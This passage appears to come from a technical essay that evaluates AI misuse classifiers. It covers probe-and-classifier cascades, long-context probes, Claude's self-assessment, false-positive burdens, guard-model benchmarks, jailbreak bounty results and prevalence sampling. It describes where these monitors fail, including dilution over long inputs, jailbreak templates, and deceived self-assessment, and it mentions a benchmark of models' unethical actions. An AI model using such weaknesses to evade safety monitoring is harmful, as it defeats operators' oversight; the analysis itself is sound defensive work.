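In the final system, the probe screens everything and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines what it escalates. The system doesn't discard the probe's score at that point. It combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Combining the probe with the external classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. The combination also stopped more attacks than either alone. In these experiments the team chose the weights that worked best on the test set, which tends to overstate performance, but the effect is probably small because equal weights did nearly as well.

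The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so the formula gives *C* ≈ 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This cuts compute by a factor of about 7.9, in line with the roughly eightfold saving that Sharma and colleagues report. Multiplying by the earlier factor of 5.4 gives their headline figure, a reduction of more than 40 times relative to the single exchange classifier. Relative to the old pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29 times.

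| System | Compute, relative to the first generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without acting on it. The deployment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have escalated about 55,000 and the system would have flagged about 500.

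Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the first-generation design, which the team rebuilt for this study, refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop therefore came before the cascade or the probe. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. Its clearest advantage over them is that it uses less compute, though red-teamers also found serious vulnerabilities in it less often.

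The flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it puts an upper bound on how many harmless exchanges the system stops. It doesn't measure how many violations the classifier catches, since a classifier that missed every violation could have the same flag rate.

### Long contexts

Sharma and colleagues cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens when they analysed their probes. Gemini can accept more than a million, enough for several software projects. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* examines how probes perform on inputs of that size. Its probes screen only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks.

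The simplest probe averages its logits over the whole input. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request have logits of 6 and the surrounding text has logits of −2. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2, well on the harmful side. In a million-token prompt, it is −1.9996, almost the same as the average for harmless text.

Using the highest single-token score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a spuriously high score, independently of the others, a 100-token prompt would cause a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. One of DeepMind's probes that relied on maximum scores caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

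The probe that DeepMind selected for further tests is a compromise. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token. The probe then learns a value *v*ⱼ for each token and an attention weight *α*ⱼ for how much that token should count. Within each window of ten tokens, it calculates

(Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ) / (Σ *α*ⱼ)

and keeps the highest result from any window. A short harmful passage can stand out however much text surrounds it, while a single odd token has less influence.

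The table compares this design with others. The long prompts contain large amounts of code, with or without a harmful request. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
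| Attention probe, short training data | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training data added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, short training data | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe misses nearly every long attack, and an operator that tested it only on short prompts would not discover this. Training an ordinary attention probe on long examples fixes the problem but raised training costs 22-fold, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe gets most of the benefit without any long training examples.

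The moving-average row is relevant to Anthropic's approach. Cunningham and colleagues introduced that probe because averaging over the whole input obscures short harmful passages, and in their tests it performed much better than the plain average. DeepMind confirmed that it catches long attacks but found that it also flags more than one in eight long harmless prompts. Anthropic's later probe is trained differently and reads every layer, so these figures don't directly apply to it.

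Real inputs also differ from training data in ways other than length. DeepMind's selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a classification prompt, missed only 14% and 21% respectively, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much as the probe.

DeepMind combines the probe and the language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to the language model. One such cascade had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, which by the cost formula means that it sent around 2% of inputs to the language model. The error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed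 attacks. The uncertainty is too wide to rank nearby settings reliably.

If the probe flags exchanges by itself, the system saves few runs of the language model, because violations are rare, and the language model can't correct the probe's confident false alarms. Anthropic's design instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage.

DeepMind's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. DeepMind acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

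### Self-assessment

A monitored model can also assess an exchange itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment records whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also includes a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the instruction or the assessment.

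Self-assessment adds little computation because it reuses the model's key-value cache. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. When it finishes an answer, the whole conversation is already in this cache. For a 20,000-token conversation, the model only has to process the self-assessment instruction and write a short reply, while a separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the start.

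According to a Bengali newspaper report, Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, each check uses about ten extra tokens, and together the checks add less than 2% to compute. Ten tokens are barely enough for a sentence of explanation, so the figure presumably reflects the many harmless conversations that need only a brief all-clear.

Cunningham and colleagues had tried something similar with a "suffix probe", appending a question about biological weapons to the prompt and training a probe on the activations at the end of it. Self-assessment covers many kinds of harm and produces a written judgment that reviewers can sort and read. Zhang and colleagues also expect self-assessment to improve as Anthropic's models do, because the model that held the conversation also assesses it. An operator with a separate classifier would have to upgrade it and pay for a larger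 model on every exchange.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false positive rate was 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's blocking system flagged in its shadow deployment. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment marks conversations for offline investigation rather than blocking them. Reviewers can start with the conversations that have the highest priority scores.

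The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it could be higher or lower than the true recall. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. It might also flag none, some or all of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall could be between 62.4% and 82.4%. The lower end seems more likely, because conversations that one language model finds hard to recognise as harmful may well be hard for another. The 78% also covers potentially harmful requests, some of which Claude refused, while recall as defined here covers only exchanges that actually violate the policy.

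Zhang and colleagues say the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, and has helped them improve their other classifiers. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone the method found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities. In another test, researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and the model still caught 90% of such cases.

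That test shows that self-assessment can recognise kinds of misuse it was not trained on, but the users may not have been trying to hide their misuse from the model. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards. One likely reason is that Claude is assessing a conversation in which the user has just been trying to mislead it. If a false story persuaded Claude to answer, that story is still part of the conversation during the assessment. However, the assessment also covers the finished answer, which may reveal a purpose that the request concealed. A separate classifier has to read the same misleading text, but an attack tailored to Claude may not work on it.

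## How well do the classifiers work when violations are rare?

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1,000 of them are violations, a prevalence of 0.01%. Assume its classifier has a recall of 78%, the rate at which Claude's self-assessment agreed with a stronger classifier. The table compares a false positive rate of 1%, also taken from self-assessment, with one of 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's blocking system flagged in its shadow deployment.

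| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 780 | 780 |
| Violations missed | 220 | 220 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 99,990 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 13.5% |

With prevalence π, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the number of correct flags per false alarm is

π / (1 − π) × *R* / *F*.

Before the classifier runs, the odds that an exchange is a violation are 1 to 9,999. At a false positive rate of 1%, *R*/*F* is 78, so a flag multiplies the odds by 78, to about 1 to 128. At 0.05%, *R*/*F* is 1,560 and the odds become about 1 to 6. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%.

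The second column looks better than it should because the table keeps recall at 78%. A company that raised the threshold to get that column's improvement would lose some recall.

### The burden on reviewers

If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag and works eight hours a day, the company needs about 420 reviewers at a false positive rate of 1% and 24 at 0.05%. Most of what they read will be private conversations of users who broke no rules.

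When there are too few reviewers to check every flag, false alarms cause them to miss violations. Suppose the company can review 5,000 flags a day and picks them at random. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, its reviewers will see about 675 of the 780 flagged violations. At 1%, they will see about 39, so the system finds only 4% of all violations even though the classifier flags 78%. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would help if violations score higher than false alarms.

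Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers confirm every real violation but also wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the 1% classifier leads to about 780 correct confirmations and 1,000 wrongful ones. More than half of the users who face enforcement would be innocent. The 0.05% classifier would lead to about 50 wrongful confirmations. A company with a classifier like the first should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for closing an account.

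### Why benchmark scores mislead

Public benchmarks usually contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic. The next table shows scores for the same two classifiers, and for a program that never flags anything, on a benchmark that is half violations and on the company's traffic.

| | Never flags | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced benchmark | 50% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
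| F1, balanced benchmark | 0 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Accuracy, real traffic | 99.99% | 99.0% | 99.95% |
| F1, real traffic | 0 | 1.5 | 23.0 |

On the benchmark, a 20-fold difference in false alarms changes accuracy by half a percentage point and F1 by even less. On real traffic, the program that flags nothing is the most accurate of the three. F1 on real traffic separates the classifiers, but it also depends on how common violations are, so a score from one company's traffic is a poor guide to the score on another's.

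Another common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless exchange. It gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates below 0.05% contribute at most 0.0005 to the total. A classifier could catch no violations at those rates and still have an area above 0.99.

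Some researchers report precision at an assumed prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions before it carries them out, assumes a prevalence of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of cases with a precision of at least 70%. A monitor that just meets both thresholds has a false positive rate of about 2.8%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, its precision would be about 0.3%.

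It is more useful to compare classifiers by their recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate. Neither measure changes if violations become rarer while the content of violating and non-violating exchanges stays the same. The company can set the false positive rate based on how many exchanges it has time to review. If it can review 5,000 out of 10 million, for example, the rate can be at most about 0.05%.

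*Reasoning's Razor*, a study by researchers at Apple, shows how much this choice of measure can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and averaged the results over nine test sets. When the model reasoned before answering, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at its default threshold but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms down to 1% cut the share of unsafe texts it caught to 13.8%, and on one test set from 97.4% to zero. Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at the same 1% limit.

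The researchers attribute the collapse to overconfidence. In one example, a model gave a safe text a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and a 99% chance afterward. When harmless texts score as high as the worst violations, no threshold can separate them. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of the loss, but the researchers tested this on detecting factual errors, not on safety.

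How a developer extracts the score also matters. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model run with its reasoning switched off, recall at 1% averaged 30.6% when the researchers used the probability of the word "unsafe" as the score, and 10.0% when they asked the model to state its confidence as a number. One reason is that stated confidences take only a few values, so many exchanges get the same score and the developer cannot set the threshold finely.

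A false alarm rate of 1% is 20 times the 0.05% in the second column of the worked example, and few public test sets are large enough to measure anything lower than 1%. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* randomly chosen harmless exchanges, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore requires about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms. An operator can easily find that many in its own traffic, but it has far fewer violations on which to measure recall.

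### Guard models on unfamiliar data

Companies that cannot build their own classifier often buy or download one. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared several of these ready-made classifiers with general-purpose language models on the BELLS benchmark, which has 990 direct prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. The general-purpose models received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

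GPT-4 did best, flagging about 87% of harmful prompts, whether direct or disguised, and 1.5% of direct benign ones. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught slightly fewer harmful prompts but flagged 18.9% of benign ones, and it was itself the older GPT-3.5 with added instructions. LLM Guard flagged about 80% of disguised harmful prompts and almost none of the direct harmful ones. (The paper's main table appears to have two column headings swapped, judging by its breakdown by type of harm.) According to a companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, specialised products flag jailbreak templates even when the question inside asks for a hot chocolate recipe.

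Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse requires general capability. But the comparison put some products at a disadvantage, since LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), not harmful content in general. The tests date from January and February 2025 and cover only users' inputs. Although false alarms make up half of the overall score, GPT-4's winning false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still produce about 150,000 false flags a day in the worked example.

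*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, only partly supports the lesson. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and ran each specialised product only on the task it was made for. On direct harmful requests, the best specialised and general models were statistically indistinguishable, and the specialised ones were typically about five times as fast. The table shows some of the results for users' inputs.

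| System | Type | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% |

The benign set has only 300 requests, so despite the measured false positive rate of 0.0%, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100,000 false flags a day. Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, which reduces random variation in the models' answers but adds no new requests. They also left out borderline content, which probably causes many of the errors on real traffic.

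General models also outperformed specialised systems on jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues put benign requests in jailbreak templates, the median specialised system flagged 50.4% of them and the median general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests in these templates but also flagged 81.9% of the benign ones. Whether flagging a benign request is an error depends on the policy. Waibl and colleagues judge only the request inside the template, but an operator might reasonably want to know about anyone who uses a jailbreak template.

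Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of benign prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while detection rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%. The drop in false alarms is valuable when violations are rare, but 14.4% is still far too high for a classifier that screens all traffic.

Familiar test data can inflate these scores. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems, but Waibl and colleagues noticed that another Mistral model had generated many of the test prompts. After they paraphrased the generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and the other systems' scores changed little.

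Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a much larger effect. He tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Young concludes that accuracy fell substantially for all ten models.

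Part of this decline comes from the mix of prompts. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful, while more than a third of the public ones are harmless, so a guard that rarely flags anything will score higher on the public set than on the new one. Young publishes enough figures to calculate recall separately. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy halved, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but there is no sign that it got worse at detecting harmful prompts. Its recall was about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

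Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new prompts could just be harder. Some of the new prompts are also not clearly violations. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access a vendor database. This could be an ordinary question or the start of a fraud, so a guard model that allows it has not clearly made a mistake.

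*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, from an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But the unseen prompts come from JailbreakBench, whose harmful requests are mostly direct, so a detector that relies on jailbreak wording might have had little to detect. The result resembles LLM Guard's failure on BELLS.

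Performance also depends on the kind of text. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guard models on the prompts, written reasoning and final answers of reasoning models. On the written reasoning, the guard model with the best balance of errors missed 13.65% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.77% of safe ones. That rate of false flags would mean almost 1.6 million a day, though ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the benchmark.

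### Evaluation by red team

Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the classifier. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked across them. For each question, language models listed the key details in answers from a model without safeguards, then checked the answers participants obtained against that list. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, on more than five of the eight questions, its answers scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's.

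The table gives the counts with exact 95% Poisson intervals for the underlying rates. Each interval contains the rates at which neither so high nor so low a count would be very surprising. For the final system, with one vulnerability, the upper limit is the expected count *μ* at which the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%:

e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ*) = 0.025, which gives *μ* ≈ 5.57.

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 2.81 per 100,000.

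| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The final system's observed rate is the lowest of any technique Anthropic has evaluated, as the company says, but there are too few data to rank the systems. If the first and final systems were equally vulnerable, the final one would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time. No other pair of systems differs clearly either. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first, a result at least this favourable to them would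 occur about 4.5% of the time, which is modest evidence that the newer designs as a group are an improvement.

The uncertainty is wider than this, because the Poisson calculation assumes that vulnerabilities occur independently and at a steady rate, but one person may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack. The query count also depends on a filter that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied. They counted only participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

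Conditions also changed between tests. The classifiers protected three different Claude models, and before testing the cascade the team replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and began giving participants sample questions with their marking criteria. These samples probably made attacks easier to develop, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which indicates roughly how much work it takes to find one. The participant who found it reported spending 30 hours, and an attacker who put in the same effort could then reuse the jailbreak until the company noticed. Even a precise discovery rate would not measure the share of violating exchanges that the classifiers miss, because red-team queries are not a random sample of those exchanges, and most of them are steps in a search.

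The results also depend on who is searching for jailbreaks. In the bounty programme for the cascade, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five vulnerabilities therefore includes only what the bounty participants found. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system, but this is weak evidence that none exists, given that the bounty programme missed the ones in the cascade.

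### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Every recall figure depends on reference labels, which often come at least partly from another model. In BELLS, for example, GPT-4 first labelled the prompts, and two human experts then reviewed them. GPT-4 was also the top-scoring model. BELLS evaluated it on a separate set to limit the bias this could cause, but its judgment still helped shape the benchmark.

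Errors in the reference labels matter much more when violations are rare. Suppose the company in the worked example labels its 10 million exchanges with a strong model that has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%. The model labels 900 real violations correctly, but it also labels 9,999 harmless exchanges as violations. A perfect classifier would flag only the 1,000 real violations. These include just 900 of the 10,899 exchanges that the model labelled as violations, so the classifier's measured recall would be 8.3%. A classifier that made all the same mistakes as the labelling model would score 100%, because recall measured this way depends on agreement with that model's labels.

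The company can fix much of this by having people check the 10,899 exchanges, which would take about 360 hours at two minutes each. This would remove the false alarms from the reference labels, but it wouldn't find the 100 violations that the labelling model missed, so a classifier that misses the same violations would still look better than it is. To find them, the company would need to audit a sample of the remaining exchanges.

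Human labels can also be wrong, and developers often blame them for their models' errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that 77% of its model's apparent misses on public benchmarks were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. *GLiGuard* reports the opposite problem, in which benchmarks labelled some content as safe that its model was arguably right to flag. Both findings may be correct, since the benchmarks and policies differ, but each makes the team's own model look better.

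Checking only a model's errors also biases the result. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and a guard model flags 900 of them. If 77 of the 100 apparent misses turn out to be harmless, removing them raises recall from 90% to 97.5%. But some of the 900 flagged prompts may also be harmless, which would make them false alarms that were counted as correct detections. To correct the labels fairly, reviewers have to relabel a random sample of all the prompts, including those where the model's decision matches the benchmark's label, without knowing what the model decided.

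## How much violating content gets through, and how can it be estimated?

An operator that reviews only flagged exchanges can identify false alarms but learns almost nothing about the violations its classifier misses. The classifier flagged every violation in the labelled data, so recall on that data is 100%, regardless of recall on all traffic. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision being evaluated also determines which cases get labelled. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a day and a false positive rate of 0.05%, reviewers could read all 5,780 flagged exchanges, confirm 780 violations, and still not know whether the classifier missed 220 others or 22,000.

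User reports are a poor guide to how much violating content gets through. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest tracks violating content. The researchers point out that people under-report many harms and that some users don't report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the measured amount of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

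The remedy is to audit a sample from the whole log. The simplest method gives every exchange the same chance of selection, but it wastes nearly all of the labelling effort. A uniform sample of 10,000 from the 10 million exchanges would contain one violation on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. Missed violations are rarer still, at about one in 45,000 unflagged exchanges. To find 100 of them, reviewers would have to label about 4.5 million exchanges, which would take 150,000 hours at two minutes each.

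### Sampling with unequal probabilities

An operator can look harder where violations are likely, as long as it knows how much harder it looked. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if exchange *j* is a violation and 0 if not, so that the total number of violations is *T* = Σ *y*ⱼ. The operator makes *m* random draws, and each draw picks exchange *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. It divides each label by the probability of the exchange it drew and averages the results:

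*T̂* = (1/*m*) × Σ *y*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ, summed over the draws.

On any one draw, exchange *j* comes up with probability *p*ⱼ and contributes *y*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ, so the expected result is

Σ *p*ⱼ × (*y*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ) = Σ *y*ⱼ = *T*.

This method, inverse-probability weighting, counts an exchange a tenth as much if the operator was ten times as likely to draw it. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is right on average for any choice of *p*ⱼ, as long as every violation has some chance of being drawn.

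The sampling probabilities affect how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. If exchange *j* has a chance *r*ⱼ of being a violation, the variance is smallest when *p*ⱼ, its probability of being sampled, is proportional to the square root of *r*ⱼ. An exchange that is 100 times as likely to be a violation should therefore be sampled 10 times as often. The operator doesn't know *r*ⱼ but can use the classifier's score as a rough guide. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

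### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to violating content. If item *j* received *C*ⱼ views in a day, the prevalence is

θ = Σ *C*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ.

Each item gets a sampling weight

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^ν × (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε),

where *s*ⱼ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores influence the sample, and the small constant ε keeps items with a score near zero in the running. New items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

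The system draws the sample in one pass over the day's data, storing only *m* items at a time. It picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(*U*)/*w*ⱼ, and keeps the *m* items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. This method never draws an item twice, so the formula above is an approximation, but the team found that sampling with and without repeats gives similar estimates.

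A large language model then labels the sampled items against the written policy. If *a*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ is the weight of the *i*th sampled item, the estimate and its approximate variance in a large sample are

θ̂ = Σ *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ

Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ²(*y*ᵢ − θ̂)² / (Σ *a*ᵢ)²,

and the 95% confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 × √Var(θ̂).

Suppose ν and γ are both 1 and ε is negligible. The views cancel, and *a*ᵢ is proportional to 1/*s*ᵢ. Say the sample has 500 items with a score of 0.5, of which 100 are violations, and 500 items with a score of 0.01, of which none are. The high-scoring items count for 2 each and the low-scoring ones for 100 each, so

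θ̂ = (100 × 2) / (500 × 2 + 500 × 100) = 200 / 51,000 ≈ 0.39%.

A tenth of the sample violates the policy, but violating content receives only about 0.4% of views, with an interval of about ±0.08 percentage points. An operator that sampled by views alone would need roughly 21,000 labels instead of 1,000 to get the same precision.

Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, (Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ², which falls when a few items carry most of the weight and is 520 in this example. Dobi and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(θ/effective sample size), when the weights don't vary much. Here they vary a lot, and the rule would give ±0.54 points, more than six times the actual margin. The effective sample size accounts for the precision lost through uneven weights but not the precision gained by finding more violations, so it works better as a warning that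 the estimate depends heavily on a few items than as a measure of precision.

Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. In three policy areas, adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The number of labels needed falls by at most the same factors, and by less if some violations have low scores and therefore heavy weights. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the team can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in an area's prevalence. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate the estimates are.

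In many policy areas, the team attributes day-to-day variation more to inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of topics than to sampling, so more labels would not always reduce it.

Even this system is too slow and expensive to run separately for every product experiment. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe Pinterest's cheaper substitute. They divide content into buckets by model score, estimate the share of each bucket that belongs to the category of interest, and reuse those shares:

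prevalence ≈ Σ (share of views in bucket) × (rate in bucket).

In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content. Full labelling showed a reduction of 0.70 percentage points in one category, while the bucket method gave 1.03. For a second category, the figures were 0.31 and 0.49. (Xu and colleagues altered their numbers for confidentiality.) One possible reason for the overestimate is that the filter and the measurement used the same score. Xu and colleagues warn that measuring with enforcement signals risks "grading our own homework". The method also assumes that the violation rate within each bucket stays constant. If users learn to write violations that score low, the rate in the lowest bucket rises, but the estimate still uses the old rate.

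### From posts to conversations

An operator of a language model can use the same estimator but gains less from it. A single Pinterest image may get a million views, so one label can determine a noticeable part of the total. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so every *C*ⱼ is 1 and the operator can concentrate the sample only by score.

Violations may also be much rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 100,000 labels would yield about 110 violations, even with an 11-fold improvement from using the classifier scores. The margin of error would then be at least ±19% of the estimate. If Pinterest's violations were that rare, it could hardly detect 5% changes from 10,000 labels a day.

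Violations can come in large clusters from a few accounts. Anthropic traced more than 100,000 incidents to one customer. Those incidents would dominate any count of violating exchanges, and the count would fall sharply when that customer left. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of users who saw at least one violation. An operator can estimate this by sampling users first and then items within each user's activity. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the share of accounts that obtained at least one violating answer. An operator that samples exchanges directly should treat exchanges from the same account as correlated, which widens the confidence interval.

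Conversations have zero probability of being sampled if the customer has opted out of human review or the company has deleted the logs, so no weighting can account for them. The estimate then covers only the remaining traffic, and people with something to hide have a reason to prefer the excluded traffic.

The estimate also becomes unreliable if the classifier gives a whole class of violations near-zero scores. In Dobi and colleagues' published simulation, ε is one millionth, so an item with a score near zero is about a million times less likely to enter the sample than an equally viewed item with a score of 1. The estimate is still right on average, but nearly every sample will contain none of these violations and give too low a figure, while a very rare sample will contain one and give a figure that is far too high. An operator can limit this error by drawing half of its sample uniformly,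 because no exchange can then count for more than twice what it would in a uniform sample of the same size.

### Estimating recall from unflagged exchanges

To estimate recall, the operator in the worked example can divide its 10 million exchanges into strata, or groups, by score. Reviewers label all the flagged exchanges, a random 2,000 of the 100,000 unflagged exchanges that scored closest to the threshold, and a random 8,000 of the other unflagged exchanges.

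| Stratum | Exchanges | Labelled | Violations found | Exchanges each one stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,780 | 5,780 | 780 | 1 | 780 |
| Unflagged, near the threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Unflagged, low score | 9,894,220 | 8,000 | 0 | 1,237 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 780 / (780 + 200), or about 80%.

Now suppose reviewers find one violation among the 8,000 low-scoring exchanges. It stands for 1,237 violations, so the estimated recall drops to 780 / 2,217, or 35%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A 95% interval for recall that counts only the uncertainty in the low-score stratum now runs from about 10% to 77%.

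The original 80% estimate was no more reliable. Finding no violations in 8,000 exchanges is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 8,000. At that rate, the low-score stratum would contain 3,700 misses and recall would be 17%. If the stratum contains 20 violations, a sample of 8,000 will include at least one only 1.6% of the time, so the operator would report a recall of about 80% on most days and a much lower figure on roughly one day in 60. The operator should keep the surprising result in the estimate, since discarding such results would bias the estimated number of misses downwards, and label more of the low-score stratum. To show with 95% confidence that the stratum contains no more than 100 violations, the operator would need to label about 300,000 exchanges from it and find no violations.

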